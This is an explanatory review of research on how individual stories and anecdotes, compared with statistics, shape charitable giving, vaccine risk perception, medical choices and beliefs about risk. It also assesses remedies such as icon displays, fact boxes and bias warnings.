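One objection to the replications is that participants weren't giving away their own money. Hart and colleagues asked what participants would donate if they won $50 in a draw, and Majumder and colleagues asked about an imaginary $5. People may be generous with money they don't have, whoever the victim is. But Kogut and Ritov also found their effect with hypothetical donations, so the use of imaginary money can't easily explain why Majumder and colleagues didn't find it.

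The $5 limit is a more serious problem. Kogut and Ritov let people name any amount, whereas many participants in the replication chose the maximum. Still, the measure detected that people gave less to children described as Russian than to children described as American (d = 0.24), so it should also have detected an identification effect as large as the original one.

Online participants may also be more distracted than people in a laboratory, and less moved by what they read. This might matter, but Small and Loewenstein found their effect among people stopped in airports and shopping centers, which are also distracting places.

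Changes to the materials are harder to judge. Majumder and colleagues slightly distorted the children's photographs, which may have made them less moving. Hart and colleagues moved Rokia from Mali to Kenya and rewrote the statistical appeal as a story. Rewriting the appeal was necessary for a fair comparison, and if it eliminated the effect, the original result probably came from the writing rather than the identifiable child.

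Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023), in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, avoided the problem of hypothetical donations by sending real money to the charity. Their study was a registered report, which means a journal accepted the plan before anyone knew the results. In two online experiments, 3,671 people could either take 60 pence and give a poor child 10, or take 50 pence and give the child 50.

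The researchers wanted to know whether people help an identified child out of concern for the child or to avoid guilt. Some participants saw what each option would give the child. Others could find out for free by clicking a button, and knew there was an even chance that the option paying them more was also better for the child. Someone who cares about the child should click, while someone who only wants to avoid guilt can choose the larger payment without looking.

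More than half of participants didn't look at the consequences of their choice. Generous choices fell from over 90% to around 60% in cases where the child's interests conflicted with the participant's, so some people apparently give reluctantly. But identifying the child made participants neither more reluctant nor more generous. When participants knew the consequences, 93% were generous to a child whom the researchers had already chosen and 92% to one not yet chosen. In the other experiment, the figures were 91% for a child with a name and photograph and 93% for one without.

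Vu and colleagues suspect that these figures were too high to rise much further, since being generous cost only 10 pence. Generosity had more room to rise among participants who could avoid the information. Of these, 65% were generous to a child already chosen, compared with 56% or 59% for one not yet chosen (the article gives both figures). That difference is in the expected direction, but the name and photograph again made no difference, with 64% generous to the identified child and 66% to the unidentified one. The experiments are therefore a weak test of whether it matters that the child has already been chosen, though they are somewhat better evidence that a name and photograph have no effect.

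Results from ordinary fundraising also count against the objection about real money. Lesner and Rasmussen, cited by Hart and colleagues, found that people responded no differently to charity letters about an identifiable victim than to letters with statistics. On the whole, the replies allow for an effect in particular settings, but they don't support the general claim that identifying a victim substantially increases donations. The most useful next test would be a large experiment that hands people cash in person, as Small and colleagues did, but uses properly matched letters.

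### From giving to believing

The effect, if real, concerns whom people help, not how many children they think are hungry or sick. A single victim could still distort such estimates by attracting attention or staying in memory. Kogut and Ritov cite research in which people recalled more about an individual than about members of a group. They also describe a 1996 study by Diederik Stapel and Aart Velthuijsen, in which people who read vivid newspaper reports of a car accident judged their own risk of having one to be higher than readers of a pallid version did. Stapel was later found to have fabricated data in many of his papers, so that result needs independent confirmation. The product-review experiments by Graeber and colleagues are better evidence that a story can outlast a statistic in memory, and they don't depend on whether stories make people generous.

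The reputation of the identifiable victim effect may also influence which cases people see. Hart and colleagues note that research on the effect helped encourage charities to build their appeals around individuals. If charities keep doing so, the public will keep seeing carefully chosen children, even if a letter full of statistics would have raised just as much money.

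## Stories of vaccine harm and perceived vaccination risk

Mass vaccination produces many true and alarming stories, because some of the millions of people who get a vaccine soon fall ill for other reasons. People deciding whether to get vaccinated may read these stories alongside an official side-effect rate, so vaccines are a good subject for testing how people combine anecdotes and statistics.

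### Deaths that follow a vaccine by chance

Suppose 10 million adults get a vaccine that has no effect on their chance of dying soon afterward. If 1% of such adults die each year, the number who die within two weeks of the injection is

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 14/365 ≈ 3,800.

The real number would probably be somewhat lower, since people close to death often don't get vaccinated. But a journalist could truthfully report that each of these people died "after vaccination". If newspapers covered only one death in a hundred, they would still print 38 such stories about a harmless vaccine.

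Now suppose the vaccine does kill one recipient in a million, or 10 people. If we know only that a person died within two weeks of vaccination, the chance that the vaccine was responsible is 10 in about 3,850, or 1 in 385. Medical details can change this a great deal. The chance is lower if the person died in a car crash and much higher if they died from a known side effect.

Readers of these stories can mistake a coincidence for a side effect, or recognize a real side effect but greatly overestimate how common it is.

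### Forum posts beside a stated risk

In *The Influence of Narrative v. Statistical Information on Perceiving Vaccination Risks*, Betsch, Ulshöfer and colleagues (2011) gave people statistics about a vaccine's side effects along with genuine accounts of vaccination on an online bulletin board. In the first experiment, one, two or four of the ten accounts described side effects. The more accounts of side effects participants read, the less they intended to get vaccinated, apparently because the vaccine seemed riskier to them.

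In the second experiment, the stated risk was 20% or 40%, and either two or four of the ten accounts described side effects. The number of accounts describing side effects influenced people more than the stated risk did, although ten accounts are weak evidence compared with a reliable statistic. Emotional accounts affected perceived risk more than unemotional ones, but rich detail made no difference, which is further reason to doubt that detail persuades by itself.

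In 2015, Betsch's group compared people's sense of risk with their estimates of probability. They told 277 German students about a fictitious disease and a vaccine that caused side effects in either 5% or 40% of people. The students then read 20 forum posts, of which either one or eight (again 5% or 40%) reported a side effect. In one post, a woman called Julie felt dizzy for days and could hardly ride her bike.

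The students estimated the probability of side effects as a percentage, rated it on a seven-point scale with verbal labels, and marked how risky the vaccination felt on a line without numbers. The order of the three questions varied, and the main analysis used only each student's first answer. The table gives the standardized regression weights.

| First question | Weight of the statistic | Weight of the posts |
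|---|---|---|
| Probability as a percentage | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Probability on the seven-point scale | 0.56 | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Felt risk | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The posts and the statistic varied over the same range, so their weights are directly comparable. Pooling the 20 forum users with the patients behind the statistic would give the weights in the first row if the statistic covered about 108 patients, since 20/108 is about 0.15/0.81. It would give the weights for felt risk if the statistic covered only 13 or 14. Real side-effect rates are usually based on far more people than that.

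The posts therefore distorted percentage estimates slightly, though not among students who considered themselves good with numbers. It's harder to say how much of the effect on felt risk was a mistake, because felt risk also depends on how bad the side effects are, and eight descriptions give more information about severity than one. Forgetting can't explain either effect, since about 96% of the students could still repeat the statistic.

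When all three measures were considered together, only felt risk predicted whether students intended to get vaccinated (a weight of −0.43). In a second experiment, intentions had a correlation of −0.41 with felt risk and 0.01 with percentage estimates. So stories can make people less willing to get a vaccine while barely changing what they believe about its side-effect rate.

Posts that were worse than the statistic raised felt risk more than posts that were better than the statistic lowered it. When the stated risk was 5%, felt risk correlated at 0.66 with the share of posts reporting side effects, but when the stated risk was 40%, the correlation was only 0.29. Percentage estimates moved about equally in both directions. The researchers suggest that people give bad news more weight because ignoring a danger can do more harm than missing a benefit.

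Question order also mattered. Among students who had already judged the probability, the weights for felt risk reversed, so that the statistic (0.51) counted more than the posts (0.16). Asking people how likely a side effect is may therefore make them rely less on stories when they then judge how risky the vaccine feels.

### Number of posts, cooperation and disease risk

The second experiment, with 464 people online, tested whether readers respond to the number of posts reporting side effects or to their share. Participants read either 10 or 20 posts, of which 10%, 20% or 40% reported side effects, and the stated risk was always 20%. Perceived risk rose with the share of these posts (a weight of 0.38) but not with their number, so eight out of 20 had about the same effect as four out of 10.

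This is only a weak test of encounter frequency theory, in which the statistic counts as one more item. If people judged by the share of bad items, the theory would predict 4 in 11 (36%) for the shorter forum and 8 in 21 (38%) for the longer one. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a small difference.

The posts again affected percentage estimates less than felt risk. They had a clear effect on the estimates only when participants had already rated how risky the vaccine felt.

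Another possible explanation is that participants used the posts because the experimenters had provided them, since people in ordinary conversation assume that what they are told is relevant. To test this, the researchers let 55 people skip the posts. Forty-three chose to read them, and the share of bad posts correlated with felt risk about as strongly when reading was optional (0.39) as when it was required (0.44). Putting the statistic after the posts made no clear difference either. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule out this explanation, because they supplied even the optional posts.

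Haase, Schmid and Betsch (2020), in *Impact of disease risk on the narrative bias in vaccination risk perceptions*, tested whether stories influence people less when the disease is a serious threat. In three online experiments with 564 people, the stated risk of side effects was 20%, and 5%, 20% or 35% of the posts reported them. People felt the vaccine was riskier when the share was 35% than when it was 20%, and less risky when it was 5%. The severity of the disease, the likelihood of infection and people's own sense of susceptibility didn't change this effect.

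Schmid and Betsch conclude that health communicators should provide many examples of vaccinations that went well. These examples could help offset a forum full of bad experiences, but they can't give readers an accurate impression of very rare harms. If a serious reaction follows one dose in 100,000, a single report of it among 20 posts overstates its frequency 5,000-fold. Correcting the proportion would take another 99,980 posts, which nobody will read. The fictitious vaccines in these experiments had side-effect rates of 5% to 40%, so a forum short enough to read could represent them fairly.

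### Skeptical headlines on Facebook

Outside the laboratory, a story's effect also depends on how many people see it. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to measure both persuasion and exposure in a 2024 *Science* study of COVID-19 vaccine content on Facebook.

A study described by VaccineNation, a vaccine news site, began with two survey experiments. In the first, 8,603 Americans said how willing they were to get the vaccine before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. A single piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The second experiment used the same procedure with 10,122 people and 90 widely shared articles.

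Other participants rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility, familiarity and political slant. The only rating that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health. False headlines did more damage on average, but falsehood made no significant difference once the researchers took implied harm into account.

The researchers then studied 13,206 links about the vaccine that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict how persuasive each link would be, then combined these predictions with Facebook's data on how many users had seen each link.

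Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, reports that these links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged vaccine-skeptical links lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

The figure for flagged links is so small because few people saw them. Facebook's roughly 233 million American users saw an average of 0.037 flagged links each. If each view lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 points, as in the first experiment, the total effect would be about 0.056 points.

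The factor of 46 is an imperfect measure of the influence of true anecdotes. Some unflagged links may have been false, since fact-checkers can't examine everything, and many skeptical links weren't stories about individuals. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) describes many of them as focusing on statistical anomalies. Facebook had also reduced the reach of flagged links, so falsehoods might have done more damage without fact-checking. The data also excluded photos, videos and text posts. The researchers therefore treat their total as a lower bound, but the missing posts could also change the ratio if falsehoods spread more in those formats.

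The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers tested 130 headlines directly and predicted the effects of the rest. Their surveys measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, not whether they did. The method also weights each link's effect by its views, so the total will be too high if the tenth alarming headline affects a person less than the first.

The researchers estimated that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated without this content, which Allen called a "back-of-the-envelope" figure. A drop of 2.28 percentage points among 233 million people means about 5.3 million fewer people intending to get vaccinated, so the estimate implies that a little over half of them would otherwise have done so. Even if the true effect were several times smaller, unflagged links would still have done far more damage than flagged ones because they were seen so much more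 often.

### The "healthy doctor"

The most-viewed link in the data was a *Chicago Tribune* article with the headline "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", followed by news that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was investigating. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. MIT Sloan notes that the article acknowledged the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably read only the headline.

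The doctor was Gregory Michael, a 56-year-old obstetrician in Miami Beach. The investigation into his death was less conclusive about coincidence than Penn Engineering, which describes him as a doctor who "happened to die" soon after his vaccination.

Michael died of complications of immune thrombocytopenia, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the platelets that help blood clot. The Associated Press' *Coroner* (2021) reports that the medical examiner's office classified the death as natural and said there was "no medical certainty" that the vaccine had caused the disorder. But the Miami Herald's *Miami Beach doctor died of natural causes after getting vaccine* adds that the examiners found no evidence of an infection, immune deficiency or cancer that might have triggered it. They thought it likely that vaccination could trigger the disorder, but noted that this is hard to prove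 in any one case. Pfizer, which made the vaccine, said it did not believe there was a direct connection.

So the vaccine may have killed Michael, and it would be wrong to call the headline misleading for suggesting that it did. The stronger objection is that, even if the vaccine was responsible, the headline didn't tell readers whether this happens to one person in a thousand or one in ten million. Allen and colleagues measured intentions, not estimates of risk, so their study can't establish how many readers came away with a false belief about how common such deaths are.

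### Single reports in American vaccine policy

The United States collects reports like Michael's through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), where anyone can report a health problem after vaccination. KFF's *FDA Memo Linking COVID Vaccines to Child Deaths May Boost Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the system is meant to raise hypotheses and identify possible concerns, not to establish that a vaccine caused a reported problem.

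There is a good case for collecting such reports even though most may be coincidences. For the vaccine that kills 10 of its 10 million recipients, a trial with 20,000 vaccinated people would have only about a 2% chance of including even one of these deaths. Ten extra deaths would also be undetectable among the 3,800 expected by chance in two weeks, because that number typically varies by about 60. But if all ten people died of a blood disorder that normally kills two adults in a million each year, the reports would stand out, because chance alone would produce fewer than one such death among the recipients in two weeks.

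Case reports can reveal a rare vaccine harm, but estimating its risk takes much larger studies. In CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, the physician Jake Scott writes that fatal myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after mRNA COVID-19 vaccination is "rare but real", and mentions published reports of two adolescent boys. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended adding fatal outcomes to the vaccines' labels. A South Korean study of 8.1 million doses given to adolescents found 184 confirmed cases of myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), or about one in 44,000 doses. Twenty were severe and none were fatal. PolitiFact cites a 2022 study in which the risk of myocarditis was seven times higher for people with COVID-19 than for people who had received an mRNA vaccine.

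In November 2025, Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's top vaccine regulator, told staff in a memo that COVID-19 vaccines had caused at least 10 of 96 child deaths reported to VAERS between 2021 and 2024. *FDA's Vaccine Chief Prasad Links Pediatric Deaths to COVID-19 Shots* (Halsey, 2025) reports that Prasad used the finding to justify sweeping changes in how the agency evaluates and approves vaccines. Twelve former FDA commissioners criticized the memo's claims.

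The FDA's own scientists completed a review of the 96 deaths a week later, and the review became public in 2026. According to BioSpace, they classified two deaths as probably due to vaccination and none as certainly due to it. According to the newsletter Inside Medicine, seven deaths in total had a possible or probable link. The scientists noted that other causes could also explain the possible cases.

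The staff review gives more careful evidence than the memo about what caused the deaths, but a count of deaths, whether 10 or two, is not a rate. To judge the vaccine's risk to children, regulators also need to know how many children received it and how many COVID-19 deaths it prevented. Inside Medicine notes that the staff review didn't weigh risks against benefits.

Reports of individual cases may soon become more common. *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (Aboulenein, 2026) describes an effort begun in October 2026 by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office. It includes a clinic to treat and study people who report health problems after vaccination, and a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS. The government would also require electronic health records to include such events.

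Some of this could be useful, because patients with real injuries need treatment and doctors who never report a reaction make a rare harm harder to find. But paying for reports will probably increase the number of reports even if vaccines become no more dangerous. If doctors had been reporting 5% of the 3,800 coincidental deaths and began reporting half of them, the count would rise from 190 to 1,900. Anyone who compared the two totals without knowing about the payments could easily conclude that the vaccine had become ten times as deadly.

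Electronic records could help more if they also included the number of doses given and cases of the same illnesses in unvaccinated people. Researchers could then calculate how often an illness follows vaccination and how often it occurs anyway, which they can't do from reports of suspected injuries alone.

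## Whether statistics, pictures and warnings cancel an anecdote

Health agencies and journalists can add a statistic, a picture of the numbers or a warning about bias to put alarming stories in proportion. An addition can offset a story by pushing everyone's judgment in the opposite direction, or it can weaken the story's influence, so that people's judgments depend less on which cases they happened to read about. Weakening is usually better, because a fixed offset will be too small for some readers and too large for others.

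### Adding a statistic

People who have read only stories have to guess the base rate, so the simplest remedy is to tell them what it is. In *Effect of narrative reports about vaccine adverse events and bias-awareness disclaimers*, Betsch and Renkewitz (2013) simulated a website where patients share their experiences with a vaccine. Depending on the version, 1, 7 or 17 of 20 patients had a side effect. The 458 participants saw the individual reports, a summary statistic or both.

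The number of patients with side effects influenced perceived risk least when participants saw only the summary, more when they saw only the reports, and most when they saw both. Betsch (2017), in *What drives the biasing influence of narrative information on risk perceptions?*, lists the correlations, in the same order, as 0.27, 0.44 and 0.48. With about 150 people in each group, the difference between 0.44 and 0.48 could easily be chance. So adding the summary didn't weaken the reports' influence, and probably didn't strengthen it.

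As Betsch and colleagues later pointed out, the reports recorded only whether the side effect had occurred. Colorful detail therefore can't explain why the reports had more influence than the summary. People apparently respond more to a proportion when they see it one case at a time.

In this experiment, the summary gave the same proportion as the reports, so there was nothing to correct. When the two differed, as in the 2015 vaccine experiment, participants' percentage estimates stayed close to the statistic, but their sense of risk followed the posts.

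In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024) described a fictitious trial in which vitamin B-12 injections worked for 87.3% of 1,000 patients with chronic headaches. Some participants then read about Jamie, a patient in the same trial whose headaches persisted. Her story gave no reason to revise the statistic, which already included her among the failures. Yet in two experiments, each with 431 people, those who read about her rated the injections as less effective and were less willing to give them to a child.

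A story about a patient whom the injections had helped made no clear difference when it came with the statistic. Line and colleagues take this as evidence that participants weren't simply using whatever the experimenters gave them. This isn't conclusive, because the 87.3% figure had led people to expect a success, which made a failure more surprising.

### Balancing the stories

Another remedy is to choose stories in proportion to the true rate, which should help if readers treat the stories as a sample. In 2001, Ubel, Jepson and Baron tested this on prospective jurors in Philadelphia. Participants imagined having angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart) and chose between bypass surgery, which helped 75% of patients, and angioplasty, which widens an artery with a small balloon and helped 50%. They also read testimonials from hypothetical patients.

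| Experiment | Bypass testimonials | Angioplasty testimonials | Chose bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 successes, 1 failure | 1 success, 1 failure | 44% |
| First | 1 success, 1 failure | 1 success, 1 failure | 30% |
| Second | 3 successes, 1 failure | 2 successes, 2 failures | 37% |
| Second | 2 successes, 2 failures | 2 successes, 2 failures | 34% |
| Second | None | None | 58% |

In the first experiment, the mix of testimonials that matched the cure rates made bypass more popular, but it also included two extra stories about successful bypasses. When every group that read testimonials read eight, matching the mix to the cure rates made no significant difference.

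The last row is stronger evidence against this remedy, because testimonials in exactly the right proportions still left the share choosing bypass 21 points lower than it was with no testimonials. One possible reason is that a failed bypass seems worse than a failed angioplasty, since the patient has gone through major surgery for nothing. It's hard to call either choice a mistake, because a patient could sensibly accept a lower chance of a cure to avoid the operation.

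Line and colleagues added the successful patient's story to Jamie's, but this didn't consistently cancel the effect of Jamie's story. But one success and one failure suggest a 50% success rate, while a fair mix would have had about seven successes for each failure. Betsch notes that hardly anyone posts online about a vaccination after which nothing happened, so a fair mix of vaccine stories rarely arises by itself.

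Choosing a different kind of story may work better than balancing the outcomes. Shaffer, Brodney and colleagues (2021), in *Do Personal Stories Make Patient Decision Aids More Effective?*, reviewed 170 articles for an international body that sets standards for decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that help patients choose a treatment. They distinguish stories about how a treatment turned out from stories about how a patient made the decision. The second kind doesn't give readers another outcome to generalize from. In one experiment on early breast cancer, it led people to spend longer looking for information.

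Shaffer and colleagues concluded that decision aids shouldn't have to include patient stories, partly because stories can bias choices. *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids* (2016) found that patient stories reduced the quality of people's decision making. Most of the articles it reviewed didn't describe the stories in any detail, so some kinds may do less harm than others.

### Showing every case as an icon

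An icon display shows, for example, 100 small figures and colors the ones a treatment helped. Readers can then see the patients the stories leave out, which might help them understand the statistic and take it into account.

Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, tested this using the choice between bypass surgery and angioplasty. In their first experiment, some participants read the cure rates in prose, while others also got an icon display and a quiz about the rates. The table shows the share who chose bypass.

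| Presentation of the cure rates | Stories in proportion to the rates | Stories out of proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 41% | 20% |
| Icon display and quiz | 38% | 44% |

The mix of stories made a 21-point difference when the statistics were in prose, but no significant difference with the display and quiz. The published test results imply about 140 people in each group, so this change is unlikely to be due to chance. The display and quiz also seem to have weakened the stories' effect rather than just offset it, because they didn't make bypass more popular among people whose stories matched the rates.

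A second experiment suggests that the effect came from the display. The quiz made no difference, with 27% choosing bypass after taking it and 28% without it. The display raised the share from 27% to 40%. Fagerlin and colleagues report p < 0.001 for this increase, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01.

In *Communicating the Costs and Benefits of Medical Interventions*, Ubel suggests that the display may change how the risks feel. It doesn't seem to have worked by improving people's understanding. Ubel reports that people who saw it did no better on questions about the statistics, and that it helped people who were bad with numbers no more than it helped others.

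Line and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with a less encouraging result. They gave 1,539 people the B-12 statistic, with or without Jamie's story and with or without an icon display. When participants got both, a circle around one of the figures showed that the display already included Jamie. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the story lowered ratings of effectiveness by 1.49 and the display raised them by 1.02. The display therefore offset about two thirds of the story's effect, but the story lowered ratings by the same amount with or without the display (a difference of 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.47).

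The experiments differ enough that both results could be right. Fagerlin and colleagues asked people to choose between two treatments after reading several stories, while Line and colleagues asked about a single treatment right after one story of failure. Still, the newer experiment deserves more weight because it was preregistered and had far more people per group. In the 2015 vaccine experiment, every participant also saw an icon display, and the forum posts still strongly affected perceived risk. But the experiment had no group without the display, so the posts might have had a stronger effect if it had been absent.

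Icon displays may reduce the effect of anecdotes on beliefs more than on decisions. *The Role of Information Visualisation and Anecdotal Evidence* describes a survey of medical students about a polypill, a single pill that combines several heart medicines. The display reduced the effect of anecdotes on how effective the students thought the pill was, but anecdotes still affected their willingness to prescribe it.

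Setting out the information more neatly may not cancel an anecdote's effect. *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?*, an earlier review with the same main title as the one by Shaffer and colleagues, describes an experiment on kidney dialysis in which readers tended to choose whatever the storyteller had chosen. A summary table of the options didn't counter this.

### Warning people about the bias

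A warning should help people who know the statistic but don't realize they are giving the stories too much weight. In the 2013 experiment, Betsch and Renkewitz found that the patient website had less influence on participants who read a disclaimer about the bias than on those who read a control disclaimer.

This isn't necessarily an improvement, because the website also included summary statistics. A good warning would make people rely less on stories and just as much on sound figures, rather than lose trust in the whole website. The effect also seems to have been modest, since Betsch's talk describes such disclaimers as correcting the decision process "slightly".

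Warning people about the source doesn't seem to weaken stories either. In 2015, Haase, Betsch and Renkewitz told 265 people that a vaccine caused side effects in 20% of cases, then showed them 20 posts, of which 35% or 85% reported side effects. The posts came from either a neutral health forum or an anti-vaccination website. People who knew the posts came from the anti-vaccination website thought the vaccine less risky overall, but the share of posts reporting side effects influenced both groups about equally.

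A story may influence readers even if they don't find it plausible. Shaffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which reading actual VAERS reports made people less willing to accept the HPV vaccine, although the stories weren't particularly plausible.

Warning donors about a bias made them less generous to Rokia, but later experiments failed to find that bias.

### Fact boxes and longer leaflets

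A fact box is a compact table that compares what happens to people with and without a treatment. It can correct the mistake of blaming a vaccine for everything that follows it, which a side-effect rate alone does not correct. Felgendreff, Renkewitz and Betsch, in *How Communicating Vaccine Benefits and Harms in Fact Boxes Affects Risk Perceptions*, gave participants a fact box about a fictitious vaccine. In one version, 16.0% of vaccinated people had a headache, compared with 7.3% of people who received a placebo. Nearly half of the headaches after vaccination would therefore have happened anyway.

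In two preregistered experiments, the researchers analyzed the answers of 430 and 541 people who had passed a comprehension test on the box. Doubling the rates of fever, headache and rash raised perceived risk only slightly, with a partial eta squared of 0.012 in both experiments (a d of about 0.22). The vaccine's effectiveness had a larger effect (0.083 and 0.054). People felt a less effective vaccine was riskier even when its side effects were the same.

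About a quarter of participants in the first experiment and a third in the second failed the test. With them included, the effect of side-effect rates in the first experiment was no longer significant. Neither experiment included a story, so the experiments don't test whether a fact box can cancel one. But if doubling a side-effect rate barely changes felt risk when people haven't read a story, the rate probably won't outweigh a frightening story.

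Adding an explanation to the box may not help much. *Explaining seasonality increases perceived effectiveness of influenza vaccination* found that neither a plain explanation nor a narrative analogy significantly changed felt risk or the intention to get vaccinated.

Line and colleagues also tested full decision aids about epidurals, hormonal IUDs (contraceptive devices placed in the womb) and HPV tests. The 1,408 participants had to spend at least 8 to 15 seconds on each page. Some first read a real patient's account of a bad experience. These accounts reduced willingness to try or recommend the treatments by 0.22 on the model's scale (95% interval 0.06 to 0.37). Icon displays made little difference.

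This effect is much smaller than that of Jamie's story, but we can't attribute the difference to the leaflets, because the treatments and stories also differed. The patients also described side effects in some detail, so readers may have had good reason to consider their accounts.

### Asking people for their own evidence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Evidence about Your Symptoms*, studied how people judge whether they have a disorder after reading about it on social media. In their first experiment, 104 participants read five posts on a simulated social network before rating their own symptoms of adult ADHD. The posts were factual accounts of ADHD, exaggerated accounts of it, or posts about other disorders.

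The factual posts distorted people's ratings most, although the researchers had expected the exaggerated ones to. Fact-checking can't fix this distortion, because those posts were already accurate. Participants who recognized themselves in the posts tended to disregard evidence from their own lives.

A second experiment, with 100 people, compared three chatbots that asked about symptoms. One also asked users to consider their evidence, and another asked them to imagine how things might have been different (counterfactual thinking). These prompts reduced the bias. The result is tentative because the sample was small, and it concerns people's views of their own symptoms, not how common they think ADHD is.

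Simply asking people for a probability before they judge how risky something feels may also help, as in the 2015 vaccine experiment.

### Whether the remedies last

Most of these experiments measured people's judgments soon after the remedy, which favors remedies that depend on remembering a number. People in the product-review experiments forgot statistics much sooner than stories, so a statistic that offsets a story at first may have little effect later.

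The effects of a story can apparently last for weeks. Shaffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who read a news story about a woman's severe allergic reaction to an over-the-counter medicine used the medicine less over the next two weeks than they had before. A useful experiment would give people a story with or without an icon display, then ask for their estimates and decisions a few weeks later. Until there is good evidence that a remedy lasts, it makes sense to show people the figures again when they make a decision.

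### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Effect on estimated probability | Effect on felt risk or choice | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a statistic | Keeps percentage estimates close to the true rate | Stories still have a clear influence | Fairly strong, from several experiments |
| Matching stories to the rate | Not measured | Doesn't restore the choices people make without stories | Weak, from two experiments with hypothetical choices |
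| Icon display | A small story effect remains; ratings of effectiveness improve | Removed the story effect in one experiment, only offset it in a larger one | Moderate but conflicting |
| Quiz about the figures | Not measured | None found | Weak, from one experiment |
| Warning about bias | Not measured | Reduces the influence of the whole website, perhaps including its statistics | Weak, from one experiment |
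| Naming a biased source | Not measured | Lowers felt risk but doesn't weaken the stories | Weak, from one experiment |
| Fact box | Not measured | Side-effect rates change felt risk slightly | Moderate for the box alone, none against a story |
| Chatbot that prompts reflection | Not measured; reduces overrating of one's own symptoms | Not measured | Weak, from one small experiment |

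## How news and public debate multiply rare true cases

A single true case can reach tens of millions of people, as the "healthy doctor" headline did. Editors choose which cases to report, and readers, activists and officials then repeat some of them until a rare danger seems common.

### What people die from and what the news covers

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths in 2023 with coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. It includes the 12 leading causes of death, plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism. These 15 causes accounted for about 76% of all deaths. For each outlet, the researchers counted the online articles that mentioned each cause more than once, then calculated each cause's share of the total.

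Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received about 7% of the coverage. Heart disease accounted for 29% of deaths but 2.8% of New York Times coverage, and cancer for 27% of deaths but 4.1% of the paper's coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of all coverage, although homicide caused less than 1% of the deaths and terrorism killed only 16 people. Homicide's share of New York Times coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's share of coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths.

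The figure for terrorism exaggerates the mismatch. In notes on the method, also titled *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, Acisu (2025) explains that the count included articles about terrorism in conflicts. The search was not limited to the United States, but the 16 deaths were all American. Even if nine in ten of the terrorism articles were about other countries, the ratio would still be about 1,800. The search for homicide could also pick up articles about assaults that killed nobody. A check on more than 200 American news sources gave similar results.

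The researchers don't think coverage should match the death statistics. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so matching coverage would repeat the same headline daily. The problem is that readers may treat the news as a representative sample of what happens, which may be one reason many people believe crime is rising when it is falling. Comparing outlets won't help much, because all three outlets studied covered a similar mix of causes of death. Someone who distrusts Fox News and turns to the New York Times may take the similarity as confirmation.

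### How a belief spreads

Editors' taste for the unusual doesn't explain why one polluted site stays in the news for years while another goes unnoticed. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, proposed that beliefs about risk can spread through an availability cascade, in which each public mention of a danger makes it seem more plausible and prompts further mentions. For a waste dump, the process could go like this:

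1. Some people who live near the dump fall ill, and a local newspaper reports it.
2. Ames says the dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but believes it because Ames seems to. Cotton would have dismissed the idea from one person but takes it seriously from two. Douglas and then Entin accept it because everyone else apparently does.
3. Other residents aren't convinced but keep quiet or pretend to agree, because doubt would make them look callous. Their neighbors count them as believers too.
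4. Activists publicize the most alarming cases. Kuran and Sunstein call such people availability entrepreneurs, and include companies and politicians among them. Many sincerely believe what they say.
5. The public demands action. Officials who respond create more news, and their response seems to confirm the danger.

It's sensible to learn from other people when you know little yourself, and Kuran and Sunstein stress that joining such a cascade can be rational. The mistake is to treat copied opinions as independent ones. Suppose a warning from someone with their own evidence doubles the odds that the dump is dangerous. Four independent warnings would multiply the odds by 16. Entin has heard four warnings, but if only Ames had any evidence, the four together should only double the odds.

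Kuran and Sunstein's theory relies on the availability heuristic, but not on the disputed idea that people judge how common something is by how easy it feels to recall examples, because people who hear more reports can remember more of them.

### How one extra speaker can decide the outcome

People differ in how much agreement they need to see before they speak up. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does.

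Suppose ten neighbors have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where a threshold is the number of people a neighbor must hear say that the dump is dangerous before saying so too. The neighbor with a threshold of 0 says it is dangerous. Everyone else needs to hear at least two people, so nobody joins in.

Now suppose an activist from outside the street says the same thing:

| Round | People already speaking | Thresholds of those who join |
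|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 and 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 and 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 and 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |

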